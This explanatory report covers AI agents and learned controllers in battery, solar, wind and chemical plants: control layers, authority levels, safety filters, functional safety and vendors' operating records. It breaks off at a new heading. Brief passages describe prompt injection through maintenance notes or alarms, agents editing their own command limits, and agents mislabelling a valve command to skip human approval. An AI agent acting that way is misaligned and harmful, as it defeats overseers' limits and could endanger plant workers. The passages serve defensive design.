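# AI agents in the control of battery, solar and wind plants, and the limits on their authority over physical equipment

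## How these plants are controlled and where an agent can enter

An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions towards a goal and carries them out through other systems. In power plants and factories, learned models have mostly done analysis, such as forecasting electricity prices or sunshine, or flagging a bearing that is running hot. Some now send commands to the equipment. Those commands pass through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and drive physical equipment. Each command ends at an actuator, a device that turns it into a physical effect. Valves, breakers and the motors that adjust the angle of a wind turbine's blades are all actuators.

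Battery, solar and wind plants are well suited to AI agents. Electronics already execute nearly every command in them, often with nobody on site, and a battery's income depends on decisions that recur every few minutes. California, for example, runs a day-ahead, a fifteen-minute and a five-minute market. The research firm Modo Energy found that batteries there earned 28% of their August 2026 revenue on the month's best five days. These plants also hold enough energy to start fires and kill people. How much harm an agent could do depends on where its commands enter the chain of control and on which commands the equipment further down will block.

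### One discharge command, from price to cells

Take a battery in Texas that can deliver 100 MW and holds 200 MWh, enough for two hours at full power. It stands beside a solar farm and shares the farm's grid connection. It is early evening, solar output is falling, power prices are rising, and the battery is about to discharge at 40 MW.

The command begins as an offer that the owner's trading software submits after forecasting prices. The offer is a curve that gives the price at which the battery will charge or discharge each megawatt. *Energy Storage Resources* (2026), a training course from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, explains that every five minutes the operator's dispatch software looks for the cheapest mix of plants that keeps the grid within its limits, and sends each plant a base point, the output it should reach. The same run awards reserves, capacity that a plant holds back for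 when the grid needs it. Slides on the Texas market from ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, describe the calculation as comparing each megawatt's value as energy with its value as reserve.

A battery must also store enough energy to keep delivering for the required time. One of the Texas reserves requires four hours of delivery, so even a full 200 MWh battery could sell no more than 50 MW of it.

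Between the five-minute runs, ERCOT sends the plant an updated setpoint every four seconds. A setpoint is the target value given to a controller, here 40 MW of discharge. The plant must refresh the data it sends ERCOT on output, limits and stored energy every two seconds.

On site, the setpoint reaches the energy management system (EMS), the software that turns a schedule into setpoints for batteries and inverters. *Energy Storage Management Systems* (Nguyen, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) describes a hierarchy in which commands travel down and operating data travel up. The data come from the battery management system (BMS), the electronics that measure cell voltage, current and temperature and disconnect the battery when it goes outside its limits. No instrument measures the charge left in a lithium-ion battery directly, so the BMS estimates it from voltage and current, and an agent that reads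 "75% charged" is reading that estimate. A battery can also reach its temperature limit long before its low-voltage limit, and an EMS without a thermal model will then overestimate the power the cells can deliver.

The plant controller comes next. Wärtsilä's *4 ways sophisticated software improves the efficiency and performance of energy storage*, a manufacturer's account, describes its control loop. A meter measures power at the grid connection, and the controller compares the reading with the target, corrects the error and divides the total among the inverters, which convert the battery's direct current into the grid's alternating current. The loop runs more than ten times a second. If the example plant has forty inverters of 2.5 MW each, each receives a setpoint of 1 MW. If one trips, the controller spreads its share over the other thirty-nine in the next few passes.

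Inverters are faster still. *Photovoltaic Plant and Battery Energy Storage System Integration at NREL's Flatirons Campus* (Gevorgian, Koralewicz and colleagues, 2022) reports measured response times for a 1 MW battery and a 430 kW solar array that share a controller. The battery went from zero to full power within about 20 milliseconds of its controller receiving the setpoint when it followed the grid's voltage, and within about 50 milliseconds when it set the voltage itself. The solar array needed 300 to 350 milliseconds because of communication delays and ramp limits inside its inverters. A 100 MW plant will be slower than this test site, since every handoff between controllers adds delay, as the software vendor Stem points out. Wärtsilä says a full response to a frequency change takes up to 260 milliseconds with two vendors' controllers and 240 with a single integrated system, which it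 sells. Most of the markets concerned require less than 250 milliseconds.

At the lowest level of control, where current leaves the cells, the battery management system (BMS) disconnects a module that breaches its voltage, current or temperature limit. Fuses and circuit breakers interrupt a short circuit even if every computer on the site has failed.

Some of the plant's behaviour needs no fresh command at all. The controller that Gevorgian and colleagues built computes the battery's power at each instant as a sum:

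P = P₀ + ΔP(charge) + ΔP(inertia) + ΔP(fast) + ΔP(droop) + ΔP(regulation)

P₀ is the dispatched setpoint. The charge term moves the battery back towards a target level of stored energy, the inertia term responds to how quickly grid frequency is changing, and the regulation term follows the grid operator's signal. The battery uses either the fast term or the droop term to respond to low or high frequency. The droop response is proportional to the frequency change. With the default setting of 5%, a frequency drop of 5% (3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid) would call for the full 100 MW, so a drop of 0.3 Hz adds about 10 MW to the 40 MW. The fast reserve in Texas triggers at 59.85 Hz, and ERCOT expects the response within 15 cycles (a quarter of a second).

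An agent that needs several seconds to answer is too slow to take part in droop control, but it could change the settings. A wrong droop setting would go unnoticed until a grid disturbance, when the electronics would act on it too quickly for anyone to intervene.

| Layer | What it sets | Timescale | What a bad command can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market offer and schedule | When to charge and discharge, and at what price | Five minutes to a day | Lose money; leave the battery empty when the grid calls on its reserve |
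| EMS | Power target for the battery | Seconds | Wear or heat the cells, up to the BMS limits |
| Plant controller | Each inverter's share | About a tenth of a second | Disturb voltage at the grid connection; trip the plant |
| Inverter | Current and voltage | Milliseconds | Damage power electronics and nearby equipment |
| BMS and protection | Whether the battery stays connected | Continuous | With limits altered or disabled: overcharging, fire, toxic gas |

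The danger to people grows towards the bottom of the table, though not evenly. As long as the BMS works, a bad schedule only loses money and shortens battery life. If the BMS is disabled, the same schedule can push cells into thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that spreads from cell to cell. Some dangers aren't covered by any electrical limit. A command to close a breaker while a technician is working on the circuit can kill, which is why crews lock equipment out by hand before they touch it. A plant diagram in IEEE Electrification Magazine (2021) also includes fire protection, gas detection, ventilation and a controller for the battery enclosure. An agent with access to the ventilation could make a fault worse without sending a power command.

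### The levers of solar and wind plants

A solar farm's main controls are its inverters and, where the modules sit on trackers, the motors that tilt the rows to follow the sun. The inverters can hold output below what the sunshine allows, which is safe for the modules and loses only the energy the farm could have generated. In high wind, the motors must move the rows to a stow angle that protects them from damage. A command that keeps the rows at the wrong angle in a storm can wreck a large part of the farm.

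Wind turbines put far more moving mass under software control. Pitch motors rotate each blade about its long axis, at a few degrees a second, to take more or less power from the wind. Yaw motors turn the nacelle and rotor to face the wind, much more slowly. A power limit caps the output, and the turbine's controller sets the blade pitch and generator torque to meet it. Pitch is the most hazardous of these controls, because turning the blades edge-on to the wind is the main way to stop the rotor, and a rotor that speeds up unchecked can destroy the turbine. A site-level agent would normally send a power limit or a yaw offset and leave pitch to the turbine's own controller.

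### The Purdue Model

Engineers use the Purdue Model to sort the computers of an industrial site by their distance from the equipment. Level 0 is the field devices, such as sensors, breakers and tracker motors. Level 1 is the local controllers, including the BMS, the inverters' internal controls and the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs fixed control logic and drives actuators directly. Level 2 supervises a single process and includes the plant controller and the operators' screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the EMS and the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the trading software runs.

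In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partner agencies from the United States and five other countries. It places predictive machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In its examples, some PLCs at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Models at level 2 are used to detect early signs of equipment trouble, and those at level 3 to predict maintenance needs or provide advice to operators. The guidance names AI agents only at the business levels, where they improve workflows.

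This describes typical uses, not the agencies' recommendations on human oversight, and individual plants can differ. The levels are also a poor guide to physical reach. The trading software in the example is at level 4, far from any actuator, but its offer caused 40 MW to flow. An agent in the trading office that is authorized to submit offers therefore already has some control over the battery, and the checks in the layers below are the only physical safeguards.

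### Four things that people call AI control

A vendor that advertises an "AI-controlled" battery could mean any of several quite different kinds of software. Definitions of AI do not narrow this down much. CISA and ASD's ACSC count even ladder logic, the traditional programming of PLCs, as a form of AI, although their guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents.

Most battery dispatch today needs no learned decision-maker. An optimiser with fixed equations can do it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the task as maximising revenue subject to market rules and the battery's physical limits. For the example plant, a minimal version is:

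maximise Σ pₜ (dₜ − cₜ) Δt

subject to Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ + η cₜ Δt − dₜ Δt, with 0 ≤ Eₜ ≤ 200 and 0 ≤ cₜ, dₜ ≤ 100

Here pₜ is the price in period t, dₜ and cₜ are discharging and charging power in MW, Δt is the length of the period in hours, Eₜ is the stored energy in MWh, and η is the share of the charging energy that the battery can return. Commercial versions add reserves, wear and yes-or-no choices. *Energy Storage Software*, a paper from the vendor Codibly, describes the result as standard mixed-integer programming. An engineer can read the limits directly from the formulas, and if the measurements are right, the planned stored energy will never exceed 200 MWh.

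The prices pₜ often come from a predictive model, which learns from past data to estimate a number, such as tomorrow's price, the solar farm's output at 4 pm or the chance that a fan will fail. The model sends no commands, but the optimiser acts on its forecasts, so a bad forecast still affects when the battery charges and discharges. The optimiser's limits hold however bad the forecast is.

A reinforcement-learning controller removes that separation. It learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which action to take in each state. During training, a reward, such as revenue minus a penalty for wear, scores its performance. After training, it maps measurements directly to a setpoint, fast enough for many control loops. Unless engineers add a separate check, only its training keeps it within the limits. It is less reliable in states that the simulator never produced and when the reward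 left something out.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions and call software tools. Asked to "prepare the site for tonight's heatwave", it could read the forecast, look up the battery's manual, run the optimiser and write a setpoint. Its main appeal is that it can handle requests nobody programmed in advance. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC note that language models usually contain deliberate randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs, and that they can fabricate plausible data. The agencies also note that AI systems are open to prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker acts as an instruction. A maintenance note or an alarm message could carry such text.

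These differences limit what a test result can show. A year of safe operation by a reinforcement-learning controller is evidence about one fixed mapping in that year's conditions, not about a language model that composes a new plan for each request. A language model's good score on questions about batteries also doesn't show how it would behave with write access to one. In mixed systems, which are common, the main thing to establish is which component determines the final setpoint.

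### Six levels of authority

An owner can let an agent do less than it is capable of. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability, and defines five levels for agents in general. Industry has not yet agreed on a scale. A working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, is preparing a series on industrial agents, but Legat (2026), in *Autonomous Agents in Control*, listed the part on autonomy levels as still in preparation in June 2026. For physical plants, six levels of authority cover the important distinctions.

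| Authority level | Example at the 100 MW battery |
|---|---|
| Read | The agent reads cell temperatures and reports that one module runs hot |
| Recommend | It advises 40 MW of discharge from 7 pm; an operator decides and types in the setpoint |
| Write after approval | It prepares the 40 MW command, which goes to the EMS once an operator confirms it |
| Write within limits | It sends any setpoint up to 60 MW in either direction, in steps of at most 10 MW, without asking |
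| Change limits or control logic | It raises the 60 MW limit to 100, or rewrites the EMS rule that reduces power when cells are warm |
| Act on safety functions | It changes the temperature at which the BMS disconnects a module, or resets a protection relay that has tripped |

*Write within limits* already exists on real equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent for an industrial air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant consists of commercial machines under a PLC, and several research groups use it every day. All the agent's commands go through one write path, where ordinary code runs a fixed series of checks on each one. The agent must have permission to change that data point in this run, and the value must be within its allowed range. The code refuses the command if an operator has recently adjusted the plant by hand. It also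 limits the size of each change, the total change per hour and per run, and how soon one change can follow another. If the command passes, the code writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, including those it refuses. Control engineers call such a checker a safety filter.

The cumulative limit is easy to overlook, but without it an agent could take the battery from zero to 100 MW in ten steps that each stay within the step limit. Without the check for recent human input, the agent could turn the power back up a minute after an operator turned it down by hand.

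The largest increase in authority in the table is from writing commands within limits to changing the limits themselves. If an agent can't change its limits, an engineer can work out the worst it could do, because the limits apply to every command regardless of the model's reasoning. An agent that can edit its own limits has no such bound. Its level of authority depends on its access rights rather than its instructions. If the agent's account on the EMS can edit control logic, the agent has that level of authority even if its prompt forbids such edits.

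### Functional safety, and how it differs from cybersecurity

Equipment that keeps people safe when control fails has its own engineering discipline, called functional safety. IEC (2022), in an overview of its standard IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. This includes a sensor that detects overheating and opens a breaker, but not a blast wall, which protects people without responding to anything.

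Engineers separate everyday control from protection. The British workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that everyday control systems normally serve flexible operation and maximum production rather than accident prevention, although their failures often lead to accidents. A protection system operates independently of everyday control and brings the plant to a safe state. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the traditional arrangement, in which the two systems share no connection and a failure of one cannot disable the other. Some newer designs combine control and safety in one product or let them exchange data, which is convenient but gives an agent on the control network a possible path to the safety functions.

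Control and protection are less separate in a battery than in a chemical plant. The battery management system (BMS) supplies the data that the energy management system (EMS) uses to plan the evening's trading, and it also disconnects overheating modules. A faulty temperature sensor could therefore give wrong readings to both the agent and the protection system. Fuses, breakers and separate gas detectors do not depend on that sensor.

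The standard specifies how reliable a protective function must be using a safety integrity level (SIL), a graded target from 1 to 4 for how rarely the function may fail dangerously. SIL 1 means a risk reduction of between 10 and 100 times, and each further level multiplies that by ten, up to 100,000 times at SIL 4. The level applies to a function, such as "disconnect the module above this temperature", not to a whole battery or computer. In an example from IEC, a fault would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection. A function with a risk reduction of 80, which is within SIL 1, reduces that to once in 800 years.

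The arithmetic depends on how often the plant is assumed to need protection. If an agent seeking revenue drove the battery into dangerous states ten times as often as the designers assumed, the same function would allow a death about once in 80 years, even though the protection system would be unchanged and its certificate still valid.

The standard's treatment of failure is also hard to apply to learned software. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, software, maintenance or modification. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from component data. A learned model's bad response to an unfamiliar state is a systematic failure, and it will recur whenever the state does. Systematic failures caused most of the 34 control-system incidents in a British study cited by the IEC. The primary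 cause was the specification in 44% of cases and a change after commissioning in another 20%. An agent with authority over control logic would routinely make changes after commissioning.

Cybersecurity is distinct from safety and protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" only for functional safety. A thief who copies a battery's trading data breaches security without endangering anyone. An agent with valid credentials can endanger people by sending a harmful setpoint, even though security has not been breached, and a firewall will let the command through. Prompt injection is both a security and a safety problem because it turns an attacker's text into the agent's physical command. Security measures can also conflict with safety. Locking a login screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office but dangerous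 on a console that an operator needs to stop a plant. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

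## Operating evidence from chemical plants, gas plants and factories

The best-documented case of a learned controller driving industrial actuators is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant owned by the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials. Software from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, has adjusted two of the column's valves since 2022. Yokogawa calls the software "autonomous control AI", and it uses reinforcement learning, with no language model. Nearly everything published about it comes from the two companies, which both have an interest in its success.

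### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level must stay near its target or quality suffers, and the plant saves money when waste heat replaces steam. Rain and sudden cold upset this balance, and two conventional control methods had failed to maintain it. PID control, the standard feedback method, computes a correction from the gap between a measurement and its target. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model of the process to choose the targets for PID loops. Operators instead adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, covers the talk.

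Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies' engineers prepared it for the column by training it on a simulator built from the plant's design information. They then checked the trained controller against past operating data, including its response to problems, and against live data, with experienced operators judging its instructions. If the engineers could not explain a behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they returned to training.

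For the next six months the controller only recommended valve positions, which operators reviewed and typed in if they accepted them. After that it set the valves itself through the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and operator screens that runs the plant. Rule-based limits constrained its commands. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation.

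The learned controller at Yokkaichi moved from *recommend* to *write within limits* on the six-level scale of authority. It sets valves directly, which Yokogawa distinguishes from entering setpoints for existing control loops. It therefore makes the low-level adjustments itself, whereas an agent that sends a battery's EMS a setpoint of 40 MW leaves them to conventional controllers.

The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, nobody had to take over and every product met its specification. The operators were less sure at the time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators in that position can stop the AI, but they can't easily tell whether an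 unfamiliar action is a mistake or an improvement.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year. On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation through outside temperature changes of about 40°C, and 40% less steam and CO₂ than under manual control. The 40% is relative to the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not measure savings across the whole plant's energy use.

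Yokogawa also reports that the same control model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. Yokogawa later wrote that a revised, more stable model dates from April 2022, just after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but they leave it unclear how much the plant has changed without the model needing revision. By 2026, Sakura counted more than four years of use without model-related problems.

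A second developer, the Japanese company Preferred Networks, has reported similar results from its AI at the Kawasaki refinery of ENEOS Corporation, which bought the rubber business from JSR in 2022. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes a crude oil distillation unit that the system has operated since January 2024. The system monitors 24 key factors using up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once. The companies claim better stability and efficiency than manual operation but give no percentages. They also do not identify the learning method, so the Kawasaki results are evidence that AI valve control is feasible but add little to the evidence on reinforcement learning.

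### Several controllers at the Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced a larger use of FKDPP, at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated controllers run the plant's acid gas removal unit. Such units use an amine solution to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then heat the solution with steam for reuse. Too little amine or steam leaves contaminants in the gas, and too much wastes energy. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a control failure could have much worse consequences than a bad batch.

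Yokogawa (2025) calls the controllers "AI agents", but they too are reinforcement-learning controllers. The company trained them and evaluated their reliability on a simulator. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the simulations covered a wide range of disturbances and tested how the controllers behaved near operating limits. Yokogawa then extended their control across the unit in steps, as part of a three-phase introduction that ended with the core process. It connected them to the existing control system and kept the plant's interlocks in place.

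The reported savings are 10–15% of the amine and steam and around 5% of the power. Operators also intervened by hand much less often. Yokogawa called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not say how long the measurements lasted or what baseline it used, so the figures are weaker evidence than the year-long test at Yokkaichi.

Engineer Live also says the controllers can adapt to scenarios outside their training. Yokogawa is more cautious, defining its autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The company does not specify that extent, which an engineer would need to know to set an operating envelope.

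### Savings without direct control

Some of the benefit of AI comes from better decisions, whether a person or the AI carries them out. The chemical company Evonik Oxeno uses AI that only recommends operating modes at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Operators see the most efficient operating mode on a dashboard and decide whether to use it. Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%.

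The frequency of decisions is a better guide to the value of direct control than a comparison between 6% at Evonik and 40% at Yokkaichi, because the processes differ too much. An adjustment every 15 minutes means 96 a day, and one of the aims at Yokkaichi was to relieve operators of that work. Where an efficient operating mode stays valid for hours, a person can easily enter it, so the owner gains less by giving the software write access.

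The American automation company Honeywell is attempting a harder task with its Experion Cognition platform, which is meant to detect and resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell demonstrated the platform at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes both recommendations and automated decisions but does not specify which commands the agents may send. The site's owner, Borouge International, calls the project a proof of concept and reports potential gains rather than measured ones. Abnormal situations are also the ones with the least past experience to draw on. Evonik points out that historical data cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states and that some states have never occurred.

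### Language-model agents in factories

Language-model agents have a much shorter operating record, and most of their work so far does not include sending commands to controllers. The market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) counted 29 industrial AI agent products at that year's Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair in Germany. Of these, 72% were already on sale, and the most common use was maintenance and troubleshooting. The count covers only what vendors offered at one fair, so it does not measure how many factories use the products or what access the agents have there.

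IoT Analytics writes that agents have moved from advice to "autonomous execution", a phrase that covers both completing administrative workflows and writing to equipment controllers. An agent from the maintenance software company IFS Ultimo reads a technician's routine report, recognises a possible safety incident and files the incident record without asking anyone, but it does not operate equipment. A mistake in such a workflow can still hurt someone, for instance if a hazard goes unrecorded, but only through what people do or fail to do as a result. An agent that writes to a controller can cause harm before anyone has read its output.

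Two of the products that IoT Analytics describes do act on physical equipment. In TwinCAT CoAgent, from the German automation company Beckhoff, a language model turns an engineer's typed request into motion commands for a real machine. CoAgent also generates function blocks (pieces of control logic). That puts it close to the level *change limits or control logic*, although an engineer starts each task.

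The other is at the New Belgium brewery in Colorado. A language model receives live data from a centrifuge, detects when a value leaves its bounds and makes small corrections through the SCADA system, the software operators use to supervise and command equipment. A representative of Dell, which showed the system at the fair, gave the example of limiting a change to 10% and involving a human in anything larger. This is *write within limits*, and it puts a language model well below the business networks where CISA and ASD's ACSC place such models.

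IoT Analytics presents the brewery as a real application rather than a pilot, but reports no operating hours, savings or refused commands. The representative also described what a user "may allow" the AI to do, which doesn't quite establish what it did. Neither mentions a cumulative limit. Without one, ten successive increases of 10% would multiply a setting by about 2.6.

*From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes AI agents for the water, cooling and exhaust systems in Intel's chip factories. The design goes well beyond what the factories have put into use. It lets agents adjust setpoints and valves through the SCADA system, but requires human approval for high-risk actions, such as chemical or electrical ones. This safeguard works only if actions are classified correctly. If the agents did the classifying, they could mislabel a valve command and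 carry it out without approval.

The results Intel reports come from less hazardous work. They include 30% faster detection of anomalies in ultrapure water and a 15–20% cut in technicians' workload from automatically generated work orders. Bradley and colleagues date the agent phase of the programme to "2026 onward", after earlier phases that connected the data and introduced predictive models. Most of the savings therefore provide little evidence about agents, and none about agents that move valves. Intel plans for facilities to run without on-site staff in 2029–2030, still under human governance.

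Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at the industrial integrator ACS, write in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that most industrial deployments still only monitor and notify. In their example, an agent notices that a machine's failures follow its operating cycles rather than the calendar, and recommends a new maintenance schedule. They expect agents to rewrite control logic without a human, but only in the longer term. They also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules, so agents at some plants may have more access than managers know.

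| System | Decision-maker | What it does | Authority level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials column | Reinforcement-learning controller | Sets two valves | Write within limits | In use since 2022, formally adopted in 2023 |
| Fadhili gas plant | Several reinforcement-learning controllers | Run acid gas removal | Write; command limits unpublished | Announced in 2025 with initial results |
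| Kawasaki crude oil unit | AI, method unstated | Adjusts 13 valves | Write; command limits unpublished | In use since January 2024 |
| Evonik Oxeno | Predictive models | Propose an operating mode | Recommend | In use at two sites |
| Honeywell at Borouge | AI agents, type unstated | Respond to abnormal situations | Recommend and possibly write | Proof of concept |
| IFS Ultimo | AI agent for text reports | Files safety records | Read; acts only on records | Shown at a 2026 trade fair |
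| New Belgium brewery | Language model | Makes small changes through SCADA | Write within limits | In use, no results published |
| Beckhoff CoAgent | Language model | Moves machines, generates control logic | Write on request; can produce new logic | Demonstration |
| Intel facilities | Agents and predictive models | Draft work orders; setpoints in the design | Recommend; write after approval for high-risk actions | Agent phase began in 2026 |

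### Rare failures and untested conditions

The Yokkaichi record is long enough to show that a reinforcement-learning controller can run part of a real chemical process day after day and save energy. The savings it would achieve elsewhere are less certain. ENEOS Materials deliberately chose a column that conventional control had failed to automate, so there was more room for improvement than with most equipment. Vendors also have little reason to publicise failed pilots, so the published successes don't show how often such projects work.

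The main difficulty in judging safety from these results is that they describe the controller and its safeguards together. Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS Materials reports how often the rule-based limits held back a command or an interlock intervened. The same announcements could have come from a controller that never reached its limits or from one that reached them every week. An owner deciding whether to widen a controller's limits would need logs of blocked commands, which would distinguish these cases, more than another figure for steam.

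Four years on one column is also far too short to measure the rate of a failure that might occur once in several decades. The companies describe the controller handling seasonal temperatures, daily changes in the feedstock and regular maintenance, but not a stuck valve or a false level reading in live operation. Krans and Idzikowski warn that models that work reliably in the normal range can break down at physical extremes, and a plant that runs well seldom reaches them.

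The column is also slow. Its operators used to act every 15 minutes, so someone who distrusted the AI had time to phone a colleague before deciding whether to stop it. A battery inverter acts too fast for that, and often nobody is on site. The Yokkaichi evidence therefore applies better to an agent that adjusts a battery's schedule every 15 minutes, within fixed limits, than to one that controls its inverters.

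## Operating evidence from battery, solar and wind plants

Software already sets the bids for most large batteries on the Australian grid every five minutes. Most of this software is more conventional than the learned valve controller at Yokkaichi, because it may forecast prices with a learned model but uses fixed equations to decide when to charge and discharge. Language-model agents have also reached the market, mainly in homes and businesses. Their makers have published much more about savings than about limits on the agents' authority.

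### Automated battery bidding in Australia

Plant owners in Australia's National Electricity Market submit offers before the day begins and can revise them, or "rebid", as conditions change. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as the use of an algorithm with pre-defined rules to decide some part of a bid, such as its price or timing, with little or no human intervention. The definition does not require the software to learn. Auto-bidding now accounts for the vast majority of rebids from batteries and renewable plants.

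In the RenewEconomy commentary *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly explains why battery owners want bidding software. A battery can switch from charging to discharging almost instantly, holds limited energy and faces changing prices. Without the software, its owner would need a large team of traders or would lose to competitors. Kelly writes that every large battery in the market uses it. An average 100 MW battery earned about A$15 million in 2024.

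Mosaic, from the battery supplier Fluence, is one of the established platforms. According to Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), a machine-learning model forecasts prices and an optimiser then plans the battery's operation, subject to the owner's prices and strategy, the market rules written into the code, and the plant's physical limits, which come from physical models and live measurements. Mosaic turns the plan into bids and can update them every five minutes. The market operator, AEMO, returns a dispatch target, and the site's own controls carry it out, with the BMS as the control layer below them.

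Rebids are frequent because a change in one interval affects later ones. Suppose the 100 MW battery has 50 MWh left and plans to sell it between 7 and 7.30 pm. If a new forecast moves the price peak to 6.30, the battery will sell then instead and be empty by 7, so the owner must tell AEMO that the battery's available power from 7 to 7.30 has fallen to zero. Fluence argues that people could hardly make such changes quickly and accurately enough by hand.

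Fluence rejects reinforcement learning for this job, arguing that such methods cannot reliably enforce physical limits, including those in a battery's warranty, and may optimize for profit alone. The company was answering a regulator's concern that bidding algorithms might learn to collude, so it had a reason to stress the difference between its own methods and reinforcement learning. Its objection is sound for a learned controller that acts alone, but weaker for one whose commands pass through separate rule-based limits, as they do at Yokkaichi.

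Fluence says every plant has traders on shift around the clock who can steer the optimiser, impose hard constraints or write a bid by hand. On several days of extreme prices in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual, which Fluence interprets as a sign that traders had stepped in. But a day has 288 five-minute intervals, and on ordinary days nobody needs to approve each bid. The optimiser's authority level is *write within limits*, and a person sets the strategy and can intervene.

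The AER considers it riskier to send automated bids straight to AEMO if the owner cannot verify or adjust them. It is concerned with compliance, including the rule that a plant must be able to deliver what it bids. It suggests that owners log each decision's inputs, logic and outputs. These logs would also help an engineer investigate a physical incident.

A poor bid can lose a great deal of money without damaging any equipment. On the evening of 21 June 2026, the price in South Australia twice reached the market cap of A$20,300/MWh. At that price, a battery discharging at 100 MW earns about A$169,000 in five minutes, and one charging at the same rate pays that amount. The head of the software company OptiGrid attributes the differing results of the state's 15 large batteries mainly to bidding strategy and the management of stored energy (Heynes, 2026, *OptiGrid wins AMPYR Australia battery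 storage optimisation deal after digital twin benchmarking*). Some batteries were charging at the wrong moment. A BMS would not stop them, because charging at a bad price is electrically normal.

The battery developer AMPYR Australia chose OptiGrid's bidding software after comparing it with rival products on a digital twin, a simulation of one of its planned batteries. This is a sensible way to compare revenue but weaker evidence about safety, because a simulated battery has no failed sensors or stuck contactors unless an engineer adds them.

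Tesla's *Autobidder* describes a platform that both places bids for the company's Megapack batteries and dispatches them, at more than 30 projects with over 8 GWh of storage. Tesla says the algorithms combine classical statistics, machine learning and numerical optimisation, and its engineers oversee the platform's performance. The company also says that sites keep the same battery warranties when they use Autobidder, which suggests that the platform's commands stay within normal operating limits. The company does not publish those limits or say which changes need a person's approval.

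Control errors are harder to contain across the grid than in one battery. Energy-Storage.News' *'One market into many'* reports that batteries set the price in 46% of evening-peak intervals in the second quarter of 2026, and that their combined output passed 9,000 MW for the first time. If many of them used the same faulty forecast or software update, they could all charge or discharge at the wrong time. Each BMS would detect no fault in its cells, so only the grid operator's dispatch and the network's protection could limit the effect on the grid.

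### Learning inside the battery's controls

Envision Energy, a Chinese manufacturer, makes bolder claims than Fluence. In pv magazine's *Envision claims AI-enabled storage systems can detect battery safety risks* (2026), the company's storage technology chief, Kotub Uddin, says its trading tools learn from the results of past trades rather than relying only on fixed optimisation rules. The tools could use reinforcement learning, or a forecasting model that engineers retrain regularly. Envision does not specify which, and the two would need different safety checks.

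Uddin also describes putting AI "directly into the control loop" at factories and other businesses with their own batteries. There, agents estimate the strength and inertia of the local grid and adjust in real time how the inverters support it. Like changing a droop setting, this takes more authority than picking a discharge target. Envision reports solar-and-battery projects operating in China, but does not say how many use this function, how far the agent may change the settings or what happens when its estimate is wrong.

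Envision also uses AI for battery health, and says it can find electrical signs of a developing fault days in advance. Gas sensors typically give only minutes of warning. Better prediction can make a plant safer, but Envision also expects it to support warranties that allow harder use of the cells. Owners who cycle the cells more aggressively because they expect earlier warning would depend more heavily on a model whose published support is the company's internal analysis.

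### Plain-language goals in homes and businesses

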